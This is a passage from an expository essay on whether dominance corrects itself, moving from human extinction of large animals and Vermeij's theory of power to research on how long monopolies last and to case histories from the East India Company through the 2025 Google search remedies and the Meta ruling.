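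Humans have escaped disease less completely than any other check. Epidemics spread easily in dense populations, much as viruses spread easily among abundant strains of bacteria. Sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have removed much of that danger, and smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories. But microbes reproduce in minutes or hours and can evolve resistance to a drug within a few years.

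Large animals evolve slowly. An elephant generation takes about 25 years, so elephants have only 20 generations in 500 years to evolve a defence against hunters. A hunter can copy a better spear in one season and teach the design to people who aren't relatives. Other animals also learn, but people pass on and improve techniques far more extensively, so human culture can change faster than most large species can evolve.

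Slow breeding makes the difference worse. Suppose a herd of 1,000 can grow by at most 4% a year and hunters kill an extra 6%. The herd shrinks by 2% a year, too slowly to notice over a few seasons, and after 300 years about two animals remain. People could keep hunting for that long because, like the rosy wolfsnail, they had other food.

Africa lost a smaller share of its large animals than the Americas or Australia. A common explanation is that Africa's animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer and so had become wary of them. If so, other species can adapt to human hunting when it intensifies slowly enough. Even in Africa, some of the largest plant-eaters disappeared earlier, and Svenning and colleagues see emerging evidence that earlier human relatives contributed.

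### Rivalry among people did not protect other species

Humans have competed with each other throughout this history as bands, companies and states. This competition often limited how much any one group could control, but it did not limit how much all the groups together took from other species.

Suppose a herd can replace 50 animals a year. A group that controlled the herd could take 50 every year indefinitely. When two rival groups hunt the same herd, each knows that the other may kill any animal it spares, so a group that holds back gets less meat and may not save the herd. Whaling fleets from competing countries faced the same problem. A balance of power between them would have divided the catch fairly without giving the whales any more protection.

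A single owner would not necessarily have protected the whales either. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner who cares only about profit may make the most money by killing them all. If a whale population grows by 3% a year and money invested elsewhere earns 6%, the owner can earn more by selling the whales now and investing the proceeds.

Rivalry between peoples has occasionally helped wildlife by making a place too dangerous for people to use. Paul Martin and Christine Szuter studied the journals of the Lewis and Clark expedition, which crossed North America in 1804–06, and argued that game was plentiful in the buffer zones between warring peoples and scarce elsewhere. This protection lasts only while both sides stay away.

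Most large wildlife recoveries have required people to restrain themselves. Whale populations increased after whaling nations agreed to limits. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the 1960s and its beavers by more than 16,000%. They attribute such recoveries to greater tolerance of large animals.

### Vermeij's theory of power

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij thinks that human dominance continues a trend as old as life. In *The Evolution of Power* (2023), he defines power as the rate at which an organism takes up and uses energy, and argues that it has increased over life's history. Competitors, predators and parasites drive much of the increase. Crabs with stronger claws favour snails with thicker shells, which favour crabs with still stronger claws. Flight, deep roots and partnerships between species gave organisms access to energy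 they could not reach before.

In the Big Biology interview *How power explains the history of life*, Vermeij attributes humanity's unusual power to social life, tools and new sources of energy. He calls the result a monopoly with no parallel in nature. His closest comparison is a kind of tree that lives with ants and can hold its ground for about 40 years before another plant grows over it. He says humans have removed most of their competitors and "there is no force out there that limits our monopolistic power". This comes close to answering Beren Millidge's question of why no "uber-animal" has evolved.

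There are good reasons to doubt that the trend is as general as Vermeij suggests. Reviewing an earlier book of his in American Scientist (2005), the palaeontologist Richard Bambach found the central idea convincing but the account entirely descriptive, with no measure of how much competition, cooperation or other factors contributed. He also thought some of the broadest conclusions were asserted rather than demonstrated. The most powerful organisms can also become more powerful without organisms in general doing so. Stephen Jay Gould made a similar point about complexity. Life began near the minimum, so even undirected change would eventually produce a few complex species, while most organisms remained microbes.

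Vermeij's interviewers also pointed out that a species that uses little energy can survive where a powerful one would starve. One of them, Cameron Ghalambor, has found that when two closely related species live along an environmental gradient, the dominant one usually takes the better end and can't move into the harsher end even if researchers remove its rival. Vermeij accepts that the most powerful species are often the most precarious. But he thinks that greater power also weakens these trade-offs. Humans are an example, since clothing, fire and shelter allow one species to live in both deserts and the Arctic.

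Another reply is that human dominance is too recent to judge. People have been eliminating large animals for about 50,000 years and have had fossil-fuelled industry for about 250, whereas dinosaurs lasted more than 100 million years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that over 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, so it would be surprising if humans lasted forever. Humans may also check themselves much sooner, for example by war or by outgrowing their food supply.

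But a species can remain dominant for a very long time before it dies out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that the chance of natural causes ending humanity in any given year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk were that high, humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving the past 200,000 years. Any future check would also come too late for the 46 giant plant-eaters that have already disappeared.

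### What observers could never have seen

The calculation from 200,000 years of survival appears flawed, because nobody would be here to do it if humans had died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) generalised this worry in *Anthropic shadow*, arguing that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing. The same could be true of dominance, since if some early microbe had made a planet permanently uninhabitable, no one would ever evolve there to record it.

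Suppose that dominant life ruins either 10% or 90% of planets before observers can evolve, and that the two rates seem equally likely at first. At either rate, any observers who do evolve will find that no earlier species ruined their planet, so they seem to learn nothing from this about which rate is correct.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias. The basic reply is that our existence is evidence too. Any given planet is nine times as likely to stay habitable at the lower rate, so our planet's survival favours that rate by nine to one. An outsider who picked a planet at random and found it intact would reach the same conclusion. Some philosophers doubt that we can use our own existence as evidence, particularly if the universe is so large that observers would exist somewhere at either rate. If they are right, the odds stay even. Our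 clean record would then be no reassurance, but it wouldn't make the higher rate more likely either.

This matters most for claims about the whole planet. Observers would find that their planet had long been habitable whether stable climates were common or rare, so some scientists may be wrong to infer from Earth's long habitability that life regulates its environment. Donoghue and colleagues describe a competing possibility, proposed by Charles Lineweaver and Aditya Chopra, in which most young biospheres freeze or overheat and only the few that quickly stabilise their climate survive. Similarly, the rise of oxygen looks beneficial to animals that breathe it, but they could not have evolved if the world had stayed suitable for the microbes that oxygen poisoned.

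Observer selection affects the rest of the evidence much less. It can hide only catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing, and the loss of mammoths, moas and giant wombats did not. But it makes humans a poor guide to how often a species escapes its checks, because any species able to study the question is likely to be unusually powerful.

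## How long do dominant firms stay dominant?

Human dominance is a single, unusual case, but dominant firms are common enough to study statistically, and records of their sales, assets and profits go back about a century. Economists also have reason to expect dominant firms to decline, because a monopoly's high prices should attract rivals that end the monopoly.

### The case for leaving monopolies alone

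Easterbrook wrote in his 1981 essay *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, "In most cases monopoly power is self-correcting." He thought lasting monopoly power should be rare because other companies would notice the same opportunity.

He also argued that rivals can restrain a company before they enter its market. If the only American aluminium producer raised its prices, foreign producers could quickly divert shipments to the United States, even if a new American rival would take five years to appear. Large customers can protect themselves too. Once it was clear that the market for one industrial chemical could support only one producer, customers placed "stay alive" orders with the more expensive seller to keep pressure on the cheaper one.

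He thought courts were slower than markets. The US government pursued the aluminium company Alcoa in court from 1937 to 1951, and during that time Alcoa's market share fell from 90% to about 45%. But the government also sold wartime aluminium plants to Alcoa's competitors, so the decline wasn't purely self-correction.

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Easterbrook compared two mistakes a court can make. If it tolerates a harmful practice, competitors eventually undo the harm. If it forbids a useful practice, other firms have to avoid that practice too, and competition can't overturn the ruling. He concluded that courts should worry more about the second mistake. But he conceded that the long run "may be a long time coming", with losses in the meantime, and said the central purpose of antitrust law was to make the long run arrive sooner.

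The economist Joseph Schumpeter had described another way for a dominant firm to fall, which he called creative destruction. A new product or method makes the old one obsolete, as the car did to the horse-drawn carriage. The challenger doesn't have to beat the leader at its own business, but it may become just as dominant in the new one.

### Why high prices may not attract a rival

A newcomer has to raise money, match the established company's costs and quality, win customers and survive the company's response. Whether entering the market is worthwhile depends on the price afterwards, which may be much lower than the price that attracted the newcomer.

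Suppose a company sells a million units a year at $50 each. Each unit costs $20 to make, so the company earns $30 million a year. A newcomer with the same unit cost would first have to spend $40 million on a factory that it couldn't resell. If the price stayed at $50 and the newcomer won half the market, it would earn $15 million a year and recover its money in under three years. But competition might push the price down to $25. Even if total sales then rose to 1.4 million units, the newcomer would earn only $5 on each unit in its half of the market, or $3.5 million a year. If it borrowed the $40 million at 10%, the interest alone would be $4 million a year. A newcomer that expects this stays out, and the price remains at $50.

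The economist Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1987 that newcomers are easier to deter when they expect fiercer competition. If entry would push the price down to $20, the newcomer would earn nothing, so even a small unrecoverable cost would keep it out.

Customers could solve the problem by signing contracts with the newcomer before it builds. Contracts for 500,000 units a year at $30 would earn it $5 million a year, enough to pay the interest and slowly repay the loan. This is easier for a few large buyers to arrange than for a million households, since each household would rather let the others sign and still get the lower price.

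The established company also has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. In the example, competition would cut its annual profit from $30 million to $3.5 million, so it would come out ahead by spending anything less than $26.5 million a year to keep the newcomer out. Hovenkamp and Scott Morton (2019) argue in *Framing the Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis* that we should often expect firms with market power to spend their profits on preserving it. They think the Chicago School, the group of lawyers and economists that included Easterbrook, had to assume that markets correct themselves, because otherwise its support for competition would have conflicted with its opposition to government intervention.

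Schmalensee (1985), in *Standards for Dominant Firm Conduct*, describes many ways a dominant firm can keep rivals out. It can build a larger factory than it needs, so that it can cheaply flood the market if a rival enters. It can also fill every gap in its product range, or start a price war to gain a reputation for toughness. Schmalensee warns against exaggerating how effective some of these tactics are. Spare capacity, for instance, can protect large profits for long only where economies of scale are unusually strong.

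Economies of scale, the savings per unit that come from producing more, make it hard for a newcomer to compete. A small factory has high costs, while a large one adds so much output that it pushes down the price. Economies of scale are one source of increasing returns, in which size or success makes further growth easier, and network effects are another. Software developers wrote programs for Microsoft Windows because most people used it, and people chose Windows because it had the most programs. A newcomer could fail even with an equally good product, as in the ecological model where whichever species arrives first excludes the other.

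A dominant firm may also control something its rivals need, such as a patent, a mineral deposit or access to customers. Visa and MasterCard, for example, once barred their member banks from issuing certain rival cards. A dominant firm can also buy rivals while they are still small. Lemley and Wansley argue in *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation* that large technology companies have stayed dominant by co-opting start-ups before they become a threat, and give Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind as an example.

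Governments sometimes protect dominant firms through licences, tariffs or exclusive rights. Schmalensee mentions the lucrative television licences that Lyndon Johnson's relatives obtained in Texas while he was majority leader of the US Senate. But Schmalensee thinks most dominant positions don't depend heavily on such favours, so removing them would leave most of the problem in place.

Schmalensee expects these barriers to delay rivals rather than exclude them forever, because tastes and technology change and managers who face no competition tend to become complacent. The length of the delay can't be predicted from theory.

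### How long is the long run?

In *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis* (2015), the law professor Jonathan Baker challenged Easterbrook's comparison of monopolies with court rulings. Baker accepts that easy entry would correct a monopoly, but he sees little reason to think entry is usually easy or quick enough in the markets that antitrust cases concern. Airlines once seemed a promising example of easy entry, because a competitor could fly a plane to any route where fares were too high. William Baumol and Robert Willig, two economists who had developed the theory behind this example, later acknowledged that the industry didn't fit it perfectly.

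David Evans and Jorge Padilla, who largely share Easterbrook's view, list near-monopolies that eroded, including General Motors, IBM, Kodak, Xerox and US Steel. Baker replies that most of these companies were dominant for decades. By contrast, the US Supreme Court took seven years to overrule one mistaken antitrust precedent and ten to overrule another.

Two precedents don't establish how long bad rulings usually last, and there is an obvious counterexample. In 1911 the Court prohibited manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices, and it didn't overrule that decision until 2007. Many of Easterbrook's supporters consider the 1911 decision a serious error. Baker answers that the Court had substantially narrowed the ban by 1919, and that economists still disagree about whether the ban was a mistake.

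Easterbrook's defenders had already made more modest claims. Evans and Padilla wrote that competition limits how large monopoly profits become and how long they last, though it doesn't cure every abuse. William Page argued that markets are usually better than courts at restoring competition. Baker's examples don't refute these claims, since the companies he lists did decline. But a monopoly that fades after 40 years may do more damage than a bad ruling that lasts ten, so these claims don't justify leaving monopolies alone.

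Both sides also rely on selective examples. Lists of firms that lost their dominance leave out those that are still dominant, while antitrust cases tend to involve firms that stayed dominant long enough to be sued.

A wave of American mergers around 1900 provides a better sample. Schmalensee cites a contemporary list of 78 mergers that each created a firm controlling at least half its industry's output. One of these firms, a rope maker, failed within three years, while Eastman Kodak and United Shoe Machinery remained dominant for half a century or more. US Steel's market share fell from 66% in 1901 to 42% in 1925. At that rate it would halve about every 37 years, even though Schmalensee's calculation assumes the company had no lasting advantage over its rivals.

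Richard Caves and his colleagues examined 34 of the mergers that survived until 1929. Firms with weak advantages lost market share faster but earned higher profits. The researchers concluded that these firms had deliberately charged high prices while they could, even though this hastened their decline. This supports Easterbrook's claim that high prices attract competition, but it also shows that a company may profit from the same high prices that weaken its dominance.

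### Leaders last longer than luck predicts

Economists have also looked for self-correction in profits. If competition works quickly, unusually high profits should soon fall to ordinary levels. Dennis Mueller reported in 1977 that differences in profitability between firms persist over long periods. Later studies typically estimate how much of a firm's advantage carries over from one year to the next. A firm whose profit rate starts 10 percentage points above average will be 0.3 points above it after five years if half the advantage carries over each year, and 5.9 points above it if 90% does.

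The business scholar Victor Manuel Bennett found that the persistence of firms' performance was highest in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000 and then rose again. But persistent profits don't prove that a firm has a monopoly, because it may be better managed than its competitors.

It's also unclear what should count as a long time. Mueller acknowledged that his conclusion rested on a subjective judgement. In *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, Sutton (2004) proposed a benchmark in which luck alone moves market shares, so a leader whose advantage has just shrunk is equally likely to regain ground or lose more. Leaders would still often last for decades, because random gains and losses can take a long time to close a gap. They would fall sooner than the benchmark predicts if success attracted effective rivals, and last longer if success made further success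 easier.

Sutton tested this on 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, with at least 23 years of records for each. Mergers were rare in Japan, so they didn't obscure the results. Counting from the fifth year, the runner-up overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 industries, compared with the 14.7 expected from luck alone. This difference could be due to chance. But when Sutton repeated the test from four different starting years, two of the results showed too few leaders losing their place for chance to be a likely explanation.

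Another test used 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level. If neither firm had an advantage, the two should have changed places again in about nine of these industries during the second half of the remaining years. They did so in only five.

Nine of the 11 changes of leader in the first test came within five years, so a leader that survived its first few years was fairly safe for the next ten. No company that entered one of these industries during the study overtook the leader. The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leaders in at least some industries last longer than they would by chance. If market leadership usually corrected itself, we would expect leaders to lose their position sooner than they would by chance.

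### American leaders have become harder to displace

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, calculated the chance that one of the four largest firms by sales in a US industry would no longer be in the top four after four years. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, report that displacement became more common from 1970 onward and then fell sharply after 2000. The chance dropped from over 20% to around 10%, according to figures from James Bessen in Becker's Hospital Review's *innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*.

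Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the decline to software that leading firms build for their own use. Chain stores used to save money by selling the same goods everywhere, which left room for independent shops that knew their customers. Bessen explains that Walmart's software lets it keep the savings while adjusting each store's stock to local demand. A small rival would have to reproduce the whole system to compete.

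Other explanations fit the timing less well. Bessen and colleagues found that the gaps between top firms and second-tier firms in mergers, lobbying and research spending did not change when displacement fell. The gap in software investment grew much larger. Bessen adds that dominant firms have made acquisitions at a lower rate since the late 1990s. Acquisitions could still be a cause, because buying one serious future rival could matter more than buying 20 harmless companies.

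New firms still appear, but they grow more slowly. Bessen (2023) reports in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* that the median time from a start-up's founding to its seed funding, the first major round, rose from 0.9 years in 2006 to 2.5 years in 2020.

EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) sets out Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates's argument that dominance discourages the competition that would correct it, because knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. When other firms can't learn from the leader, they fall further behind and stop investing because they have little chance of catching up. The leader then relaxes because nobody threatens it, and fewer start-ups enter.

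ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) disputes this account, and recent evidence on patents also complicates it. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines patents that combine technologies in new ways. The largest firms' share of these patents fell until about 2000 but has since risen sharply, and other inventors have made relatively more use of the largest firms' ideas. Leaders may therefore be keeping their positions partly by innovating more.

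Bessen and colleagues found that displacement was more common in industries with higher markups, meaning that prices were further above the cost of producing one more unit. This supports Easterbrook's prediction that high prices attract challengers. But innovative industries might have both high markups and frequent changes of leader without one causing the other.

### Does concentration mean market power?

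The largest American companies have been gaining ground as a group for a century. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tax statistics to estimate their share of all corporate assets:

| Group | Early 1930s | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% of corporations | 70% | 97% |
| Largest 0.1% of corporations | 47% | 88% |

The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and retail afterwards. Computers and the looser antitrust enforcement of the 1980s can't explain all of it.

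Kwon and colleagues don't treat concentration as a measure of market power. Suppose that each of 100 equal-sized towns has one shop, and a national chain opens in every town and takes half the sales. The largest retailer's national share rises from 1% to 50%, yet every town has gone from a monopoly to two competing shops. Concentration can also rise because efficient firms grow. An earlier version of Kwon and colleagues' paper found that output tended to grow faster in industries where concentration rose more, whereas a monopolist usually restricts output to raise prices.

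Markups are a more direct measure, and they seem less reassuring. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) reports that the average US markup has risen from about 20% in 1980 to 60%. But a company that spends heavily on software or research needs a high markup just to cover those costs. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, although that share has risen slightly since the 1980s. The century of rising concentration is therefore good evidence that large firms as a group don't shrink on their own, but weaker evidence that they increasingly overcharge.

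### How long dominance lasts, and who comes next

Several of these records allow a rough estimate of how long a leading position lasts. Mind Matters (2021) adds another, reporting that only 17 of the companies in the 1955 Fortune 100, a ranking of the largest American companies, were still on the list in 2020. If firms lose their positions at a constant rate, the figures imply the following:

| Position | Time for half of firms to lose it |
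|---|---|
| Top four in a US industry, at the rate before 2000 | about 12 years |
| Top four in a US industry, at the more recent rate | about 26 years |
| Fortune 100, 1955–2020 | about 25 years |

These figures probably understate how long monopolies last. A firm that slips from fourth place to fifth may never have been dominant, and a monopolist's large lead takes longer to lose. The Fortune figure also exaggerates turnover, because the list excluded service companies until 1995 and mergers removed some names. A few decades is a reasonable estimate for a well-protected dominant firm, with wide variation.

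Rankings also can't show whether dominance itself has declined, because whenever one firm leaves the top four, another takes its place. Between 1970 and 2000, leading American firms lost their positions more and more often, yet the largest firms' combined share of assets kept growing. Much of this turnover may therefore have been one dominant firm replacing another, as quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels. US Steel is a different case, because its own market share shrank.

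Replacing one dominant firm with another can still benefit customers if the new firm sells something better. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested whether such replacement raises productivity. It used language models to compare the technologies that US public companies relied on between 1997 and 2019 with other firms' new patents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to rivals' inventions had about 11% lower profit growth over the next year and 29% lower over five years. Industries with more of this disruption did not become more productive on average, but the gaps between their fastest- and slowest-growing firms widened. The study leaves out inventions by private companies and unpatented ideas, so it may miss some of the benefits.

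Customers don't get back what they overpaid before a rival arrived. In the earlier example, they pay $25 more per unit than they would with two competing sellers, or $25 million a year in total. If a rival appears after 25 years, the monopoly has corrected itself, but customers have already overpaid by $625 million.

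## What ended the best-known monopolies?

Turnover statistics show how long leading firms last but give little evidence of why they fall. Company histories can help explain the causes, so the table compares seven famous cases. The dates are approximate because a company can lose one market while still controlling another.

| Company | Peak share | Years of dominance | Source of power | What ended it | Who took over | Those harmed |
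|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | All legal English trade with Asia | 1600–1858 | Royal charter, private army | British state | British Crown | Indians remained under colonial rule |
| Standard Oil | About 90% of US refining | About 1880–1911 | Pipelines, railway deals, scale | New oil fields, then a court | Its successors and new oil companies | Ruined rivals did not return |
| US Steel | 66% of US steel | 1901 to the 1920s or later | Merger | Rival steelmakers | Several firms | Buyers did not recover what they overpaid |
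| De Beers | 80–90% of rough diamonds | About 1888–2000 | Control of mines and sales | New mines outside its control | Alrosa and other miners | Some US buyers shared a settlement |
| AT&T | Over 80% of US telephones | About 1913–1984 | Patents, network, regulation | Break-up | Regional monopolies, long-distance rivals | Long-distance calls became cheaper |
| IBM | About 70% of mainframe computers | 1950s–1980s | Customers' existing systems | Personal computers | Microsoft and Intel | Buyers gained cheaper alternatives |
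| Microsoft | Over 90% of PC operating systems | About 1990–2010 | Network effects | Smartphones | Google and Apple | Netscape's owner won a settlement |

### A company with its own army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and barred other English merchants from trading with Asia. Parliament chartered a second company in 1698, but the two soon merged. From the 1750s the Company also conquered territory, and ordinary merchants could not compete with its power to tax and wage war. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

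The Company's own excesses nearly ruined it. Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, and estimates of deaths range from 1 million to 10 million. Warren Hastings, later the Company's governor there, reported that the Company still collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. By 1772 it could not pay its debts. The British government lent it £1.4 million and in return began to supervise it. The state thus rescued the Company from a debt crisis that might have ended it much earlier.

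Parliament removed the East India Company's power in stages. It opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813, after they lobbied for it, and ended the Company's remaining trade monopoly in 1833. The Crown took over its territory in 1858, after a major rebellion. Indians gained little from this, because British rule lasted until 1947. The 1833 law guaranteed the Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes, which they received until the 1870s.

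### Was Standard Oil already losing?

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. But its market share had been falling for years, so some economists think the break-up was unnecessary.

*The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) argues that new oil fields weakened Standard Oil's monopoly. Standard had controlled the pipelines around Pennsylvania and Ohio, where the industry began. Then prospectors found far more oil elsewhere. Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7% of American crude oil in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. The new fields were so large, and the Gulf fields so close to the sea, that competitors such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company could build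 their own pipelines.

In the first twelve years of the twentieth century, Standard Oil's share of refining capacity fell from 82% to 64%. Its share of sales fell most in the products that were growing fastest. Between 1899 and 1906–11, it fell from 85% to 31% for fuel oil and from 85% to 66% for gasoline. Standard still had 75% of the kerosene market, but demand there was growing slowly.

Crandall also looked for a benefit from the break-up. He modelled the output and price of crude oil from 1889 to 1917, allowing for economic growth and the new fields. He found no significant change in price after 1911, and output was, if anything, slightly lower than expected. One reason may be that Standard's shareholders received shares in all 38 new companies, so the same people owned firms that were supposed to compete. Most of those firms also operated in different parts of the country.

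Standard's early decline was probably not all self-correction, because the law was also working against the company well before 1911. The courts found that Standard had used its dealings with railways and its pricing to monopolise the industry. Standard used to cut prices only where it faced a competitor, until several states banned the practice at its competitors' urging. Crandall suspects that these bans kept prices up, but they would also have made it harder for Standard to drive out a new local rival. Texas went further and expelled a Standard affiliate, Waters-Pierce, in the years when Gulf and the Texas Company were growing there.

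The break-up may have done more to end Standard Oil's monopoly than Crandall allows. He treats the later decline as a continuation of the earlier trend, because the Standard companies' share of refining fell by 2.0% a year before 1911 and 2.7% a year afterwards. But a share halves in about 34 years at the earlier rate and 25 years at the later one. The later figure also combines the shares of companies that were no longer under single management. If Standard had stayed whole and its share had kept falling at the old rate, one company would still have controlled half the country's refining capacity in about 1923.

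Independence also helped at least one of the new companies innovate. The historian Daniel Yergin describes how Standard's headquarters refused to fund William Burton's method of getting more gasoline from each barrel of oil. Standard of Indiana built the equipment once it could decide for itself.

New oil fields probably did the most to weaken Standard Oil before 1911. The claim that the break-up achieved nothing is less certain, because Crandall's model covers only the six years after it, and the First World War disrupted oil markets for most of that time. Crandall accepts that breaking up the company before 1900, when it was strongest, might have restored competition.

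Breaking up a company doesn't guarantee competition, though. Also in 1911, a court divided most of American Tobacco's cigarette business among three firms. They competed through advertising instead of price, and Crandall reports that the leading cigarette companies earned about the same rate of profit from 1912 to 1949 as the old monopoly had. Tobacco farmers did not benefit much either, since the price they received rose by 5% between 1906–10 and 1911–15, less than inflation.

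### Slow decline at US Steel and De Beers

US Steel is the best example here of a dominant company that declined without a break-up. The government sued it in 1911, but the Supreme Court ruled in the company's favour in 1920. US Steel had kept its prices high, and rivals such as Bethlehem Steel expanded by selling at or just below those prices. Schmalensee points out that its founders created it by merger rather than by inventing anything, so it had no new technology to keep rivals away. Imports and small mills that melt scrap later took more of its business, and one scrap-based producer, Nucor, became the country's largest steelmaker.

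For a long time, many steel buyers paid for freight from Pittsburgh even when their steel came from a nearby mill. The practice declined after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, ordered US Steel to stop in 1924. So even in this case, the government did some of the correcting.

De Beers stayed dominant for much longer. Cecil Rhodes founded it in 1888 and soon controlled nearly all of South Africa's diamond mines. The company confined Black miners there to closed compounds for the length of their contracts. High prices encouraged people to look for diamonds elsewhere, and they found them. But De Beers kept control for about a century by buying the new mines or signing contracts to sell their output, including the Soviet Union's.

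This strategy became more expensive with every discovery, because De Beers had to buy the diamonds that the market would not absorb in order to keep prices up. By the late 1990s it held a stockpile worth nearly $5 billion. By then Russian producers were selling more diamonds on their own, Australia's Argyle mine had left the arrangement in 1996, and large mines were opening in Canada. In 2000 De Beers gave up trying to control the world's supply. Under continued legal pressure, it later promised European regulators that it would stop buying from Alrosa, the main Russian producer, and agreed to pay $295 million to settle claims by American buyers.

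### The government and AT&T

Alexander Graham Bell's patents gave his company, later AT&T, a monopoly on American telephones until the 1890s. When the patents expired, thousands of independent companies entered, and by 1907 they had about half the country's telephones. AT&T recovered by buying many of the independents and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. After a settlement with the government in 1913, it became a regulated monopoly and stayed one for about 70 years.

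Regulators helped keep AT&T's competitors out. Crandall describes how the Federal Communications Commission began to let other companies carry long-distance traffic in 1969, then tried to stop one of them, MCI, from offering ordinary long-distance calls. The courts overruled the commission. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and in 1984 the company gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies.

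Crandall studied nine cases and thinks a break-up clearly increased competition in only one, AT&T's. The company's share of the long-distance market fell from around 90% to under 60% within about ten years, and prices dropped. But he argues that a rule requiring local networks to connect every long-distance company on equal terms would have worked just as well, with much less litigation. The court that supervised the settlement received 35 to 40 requests for exemptions a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old.

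One of the regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and by the end of 2006 it had reunited four of the original seven. It never regained the old monopoly, because by then mobile and cable companies also sold telephone service.

### From IBM to Microsoft to Google

The government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer industry and dropped the case in 1982. By then, Crandall notes, IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began, and it was struggling to compete with Apple in personal computers. IBM had launched its own personal computer in 1981, but bought the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel. Microsoft and Intel sold the same products to other manufacturers, which soon made compatible machines.

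Microsoft then became dominant itself. In 2000 a judge ordered the company to split in two because it had illegally protected its monopoly on PC operating systems. An appeals court upheld most of the findings in 2001 but cancelled the split. Smartphones did more than the case to reduce Microsoft's power, since most run software from Google or Apple.

It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without them. IBM began to sell software separately from its machines in 1969, which helped an independent software industry grow, and some observers think the government's case prompted the change. Some also think Microsoft might have used its browser to hold back Google if it had not just lost in court.

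IBM and Microsoft both kept their original markets. IBM still dominates mainframes, and most desktop computers still run Windows. Their power shrank because customers began to spend more on other products. Standard Oil similarly kept its hold on kerosene but lost fuel oil. This kind of correction does little to help customers who still need the old product.

### Google and the rivals a judge expected

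In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google paid companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default on phones and in browsers, and these contracts covered about half of all American searches. The contracts brought in user data, which improved Google's results, and advertising revenue, which paid for the next contracts. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, so its dominance was not correcting itself.

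Judge Mehta then chose the remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025). He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for default placement, which had exceeded $26 billion in 2021.

Generative AI mattered most to Mehta's decision on Google's payments. He agreed that banning them could open the market, but he worried about the phone makers and browser developers that depend on the money. He thought most would probably keep Google as the default anyway because it had the best search engine, and Google would save billions. He was more willing to allow payments than he would have been a year earlier. At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive had called search Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" for investors. By 2025, investors were putting hundreds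 of billions of dollars into AI products that could compete with search. Mehta saw strong reasons "to allow market forces to do the work", but said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

He refused to order the sale of Chrome for other reasons. Google had also stayed dominant through lawful means, such as better search results, and he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the illegal contracts. He thought separating Chrome from the Google systems it relies on would be risky and probably make Chrome worse.

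The evidence for new competition was mixed. Searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, possibly because people were asking chatbots instead. But no rival had taken market share from Google, and its American searches had increased by 1.5 to 2% since it added AI-written summaries. Mehta was therefore relying on a correction that he expected but that had not yet happened. He also saw a danger that Google would extend its dominance to AI, so he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to its Gemini app. The chatbot market was concentrated too. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024.

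Both sides have appealed. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), a Google vice president argues that people use Google because they want to, and that the 2024 ruling overlooked competition from "well-funded start-ups". The Justice Department and a group of states want tougher remedies (*US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, MLex, 2026). The states object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Law360). The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (*DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, Law360).

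### Meta and a rival that had already arrived

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020, arguing that the company had protected a monopoly on social networking among friends by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the FTC in November 2025 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

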